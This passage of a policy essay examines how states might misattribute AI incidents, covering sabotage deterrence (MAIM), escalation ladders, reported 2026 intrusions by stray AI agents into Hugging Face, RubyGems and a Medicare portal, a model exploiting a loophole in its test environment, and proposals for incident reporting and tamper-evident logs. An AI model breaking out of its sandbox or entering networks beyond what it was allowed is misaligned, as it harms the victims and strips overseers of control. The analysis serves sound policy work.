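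The exercise is good evidence that blaming the wrong party would be harmful, but weak evidence of how likely that mistake is. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected China, or whether any group would have attacked it before learning the truth. The scenario included military options against suspected states, which may have encouraged players to consider using force. It also gave players a definite answer after a week, whereas the source of the RubyGems packages remained unknown for four months.

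### How threats of sabotage would change the odds

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that powerful states will not let a rival build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because the rival could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect states to threaten to disable each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a charge of recklessness could itself become a reason to attack.

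Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or making processors fail more often. It then moves to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. They point out that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which provides "cover to many cyberattacks".

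For the same reason, an ordinary failure could look like sabotage. Suppose one in ten training runs fails without sabotage and eight in ten fail with it. If a developer initially sees a 1% chance that a rival is interfering, a failed run raises it to about 7%. If the rival has openly threatened sabotage and the developer starts at 20%, the same failure raises it to 67%.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent acts of sabotage from causing a wider war. They argue that each side should know how the other would escalate, so that nobody misreads a limited cyberattack. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets. A shared understanding of how each side would escalate would help a government interpret real sabotage, but it would not help an engineer work out whether anybody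 had sabotaged a failed training run.

Critics doubt that governments could use such threats safely. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style, and that some attacks might have no clear human operator to punish. They note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, worries more about misreading a rival's progress. In his example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence and prepares to sabotage it. Inspections could reduce this danger if both sides allowed them.

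Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that such dangers come from the race to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since states already spy on each other and could consider sabotage without announcing it. They also say that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody can tell who carried it out. But if sabotage is meant to work without attribution, an innocent state will find it hard to prove it was not involved. Hendrycks and Khoja add that, if other communication fails, states can use early acts of sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. A developer who expected such signals might mistake an accidental cooling failure for one.

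Other RAND researchers focus more on withstanding a shock. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Resilience would also help after an accident, because a country that can restore its systems quickly has less reason to respond before it knows the cause.

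### What each side already expects

American, Chinese and British officials have all publicly linked a foreign country's AI to a threat against their own country. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means extracting their abilities, typically by training another model on their answers. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had done this since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears".

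Being aware of the copying is much less than ordering it, and copying a model's abilities suggests a wish to catch up rather than to cause damage. But an American official who had read the advisory might be quicker to assume hostile intent if a model from one of these companies was found in a government network.

*Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a tabletop exercise the think tank held on 21 July, in which members of two congressional committees also rehearsed a confrontation with China. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. The exercise may be good practice for resisting an attack, but it is a poor way to practise recognising an accident because the opponent was modelled on past attacks.

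Chinese officials have similar suspicions about American AI. In September Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China. The next day, China's internet regulator published guidance that listed "loss of control" as a core risk of AI, so Chinese officials already have a formal category for an AI accident.

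Chinese officials may still be slow to believe that a particular American agent had gone out of control. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" intended to hold China back. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. Officials who have not seen such a failure at home might find an American account of one hard to accept. That could change, since an American security company says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its isolated test environment.

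Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Asked about the forecast, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said Britain was pouring the "new wine" of suppressing Chinese AI into the "old bottle" of cyberattacks, according to Global Times.

Even if the British forecast is right, an investigator cannot work out from it alone how likely China is to be behind a particular intrusion, because that also depends on how many agents get loose by accident. Suppose Chinese hackers use AI to break into 40 British networks in a year. If stray agents enter ten other networks, China is responsible for 80% of the AI intrusions, but if they enter 120, its share is only 25%.

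### Why the blame might fall elsewhere

Developers' logs can show that their own agents were responsible. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared records and established within days that OpenAI's agents were behind it. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model had attacked an American company, which then used a Chinese model to defend itself. Anyone who had guessed from the models' nationalities which one was hostile would have been wrong about both.

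Logs help only if someone keeps them and knows to check them. When a user downloads a model and runs it on private servers, its developer has no record of what it does. A foreign government may also distrust logs that come from the company it suspects, especially if it thinks that company works for a rival state.

A government might also blame the developer rather than a foreign state. Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI over the intrusion into the Medicare portal but did not treat it as an American attack. OpenAI had come forward and the two countries are allies, which helped. A company that expected lawsuits or new regulation would have a motive to claim that foreign saboteurs had tampered with its system. OpenAI did not do this in 2026, but another company might, and its government might want to believe the claim.

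Governments have often waited for better evidence. Pakistan did not fire back when an Indian missile crossed its border, and Poland and its allies did not retaliate when a missile killed two people in Przewodów. But neither incident killed as many people as the attack in RAND's scenario, and in both cases there was soon some evidence of a mistake. Leaders would face much more pressure to act after an AI failure that had killed dozens of people and was still spreading.

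### When a real attack passes for an accident

A government that becomes too ready to believe in accidents could overlook a real attack. The agent intrusions of 2026 have made it more believable that an AI developer might break into somebody else's computers by accident, which also gives attackers a better excuse. A state could send an agent into a power company, let it copy test answers or other worthless files, and then say that the agent had escaped during an experiment.

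The excuse that an AI agent escaped would be almost worthless as evidence if guilty governments used it nearly as often as careless developers. If all careless developers made this claim, and so did nine in ten governments that attacked on purpose, it would lower a 50% suspicion of a deliberate attack only to about 47%. A victim should therefore ask for evidence that would be harder to produce after a deliberate attack, such as instructions recorded before the intrusion and logs of other agents doing the same test.

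An incident could also be part attack and part accident. State hackers might tell an AI agent to spy on a company, and the agent might disable a hospital's computers while looking for a way in. The state would be responsible for the spying and for using the agent recklessly, but its leaders would not have ordered an attack on a hospital. Investigators who had to classify the incident as either an attack or an accident would be partly wrong either way.

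### Reporting incidents and keeping logs

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a reporting system based on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to argue that it did not threaten national security. Any event that weakened this argument would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could examine the model to find the cause.

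The 24 hours would start only when the developer discovered the incident. The deadline would not have helped RubyGems, because OpenAI apparently learned of its agents' role from outside researchers. It could have helped Australia, since OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion about four weeks before it told the Australian government. But under a purely domestic rule, OpenAI would have reported to Washington, and American officials would still have had to tell Australia.

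Ortega also limits the proposal to publicly available models, although he says it could in principle cover internal use. This leaves a serious gap, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on an unreleased model. To prevent misattribution, a reporting rule would have to cover internal tests as well.

Existing laws often require developers to report an incident only if it causes harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in both the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI. Under SB 53, developers must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. They might not have to report a stray agent that quietly read files on a foreign government's network, although this would look very much like spying.

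Gomez and colleagues designed a test for deciding which incidents need international attention and tried it on ten cases. Five qualified for an international response, two for a lesser alert and three for neither. A developer's loss of control over a system would qualify even if it had caused no harm, so the test is better than the two laws for catching an uncontrolled agent early.

But the first step of the test is to decide whether AI contributed to the incident. In May, investigators thought a human attacker was behind the RubyGems packages, so the test could have excluded the case at the start. Investigators could avoid this by including cases where AI involvement was possible, although they would have more false alarms to check. The test also excludes incidents that existing laws exempt, including a case of military AI targeting, even though a rival is especially likely to mistake the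 failure of a military system for an attack.

Reporting rules also need to cover record-keeping. If OpenAI had deleted its agents' logs after 90 days, it could not have used them in September to check what the agents had done in May. Full logs may contain customers' data or reveal what an unreleased model can do, so there is good reason not to keep them forever. Developers could keep a list of which addresses their agents contacted, and when, for longer than the full logs. A victim could then send the time and address of an intrusion to all the main developers and ask whether their agents had contacted that address.

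Companies could exchange information about incidents across borders without waiting for their governments. A Korea Times article recommends more direct exchanges between companies and researchers, because a government channel for incidents starts working only after something has gone wrong. A victim in the US or China might not believe the answer of a developer in the other country, but it could compare the developer's logs with its own.

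Matching logs would show whose agent it was, but not why it was there, because a deliberate attacker would have the same records. The agent's instructions would be better evidence of its purpose, although a developer could forge them afterwards. To guard against this, developers could regularly send an outside body a digital fingerprint of their logs, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. An investigator could then check that the instructions were at least as old as the fingerprint, without the outside body having seen them. A state that planned far enough ahead could still write false instructions before it attacked.
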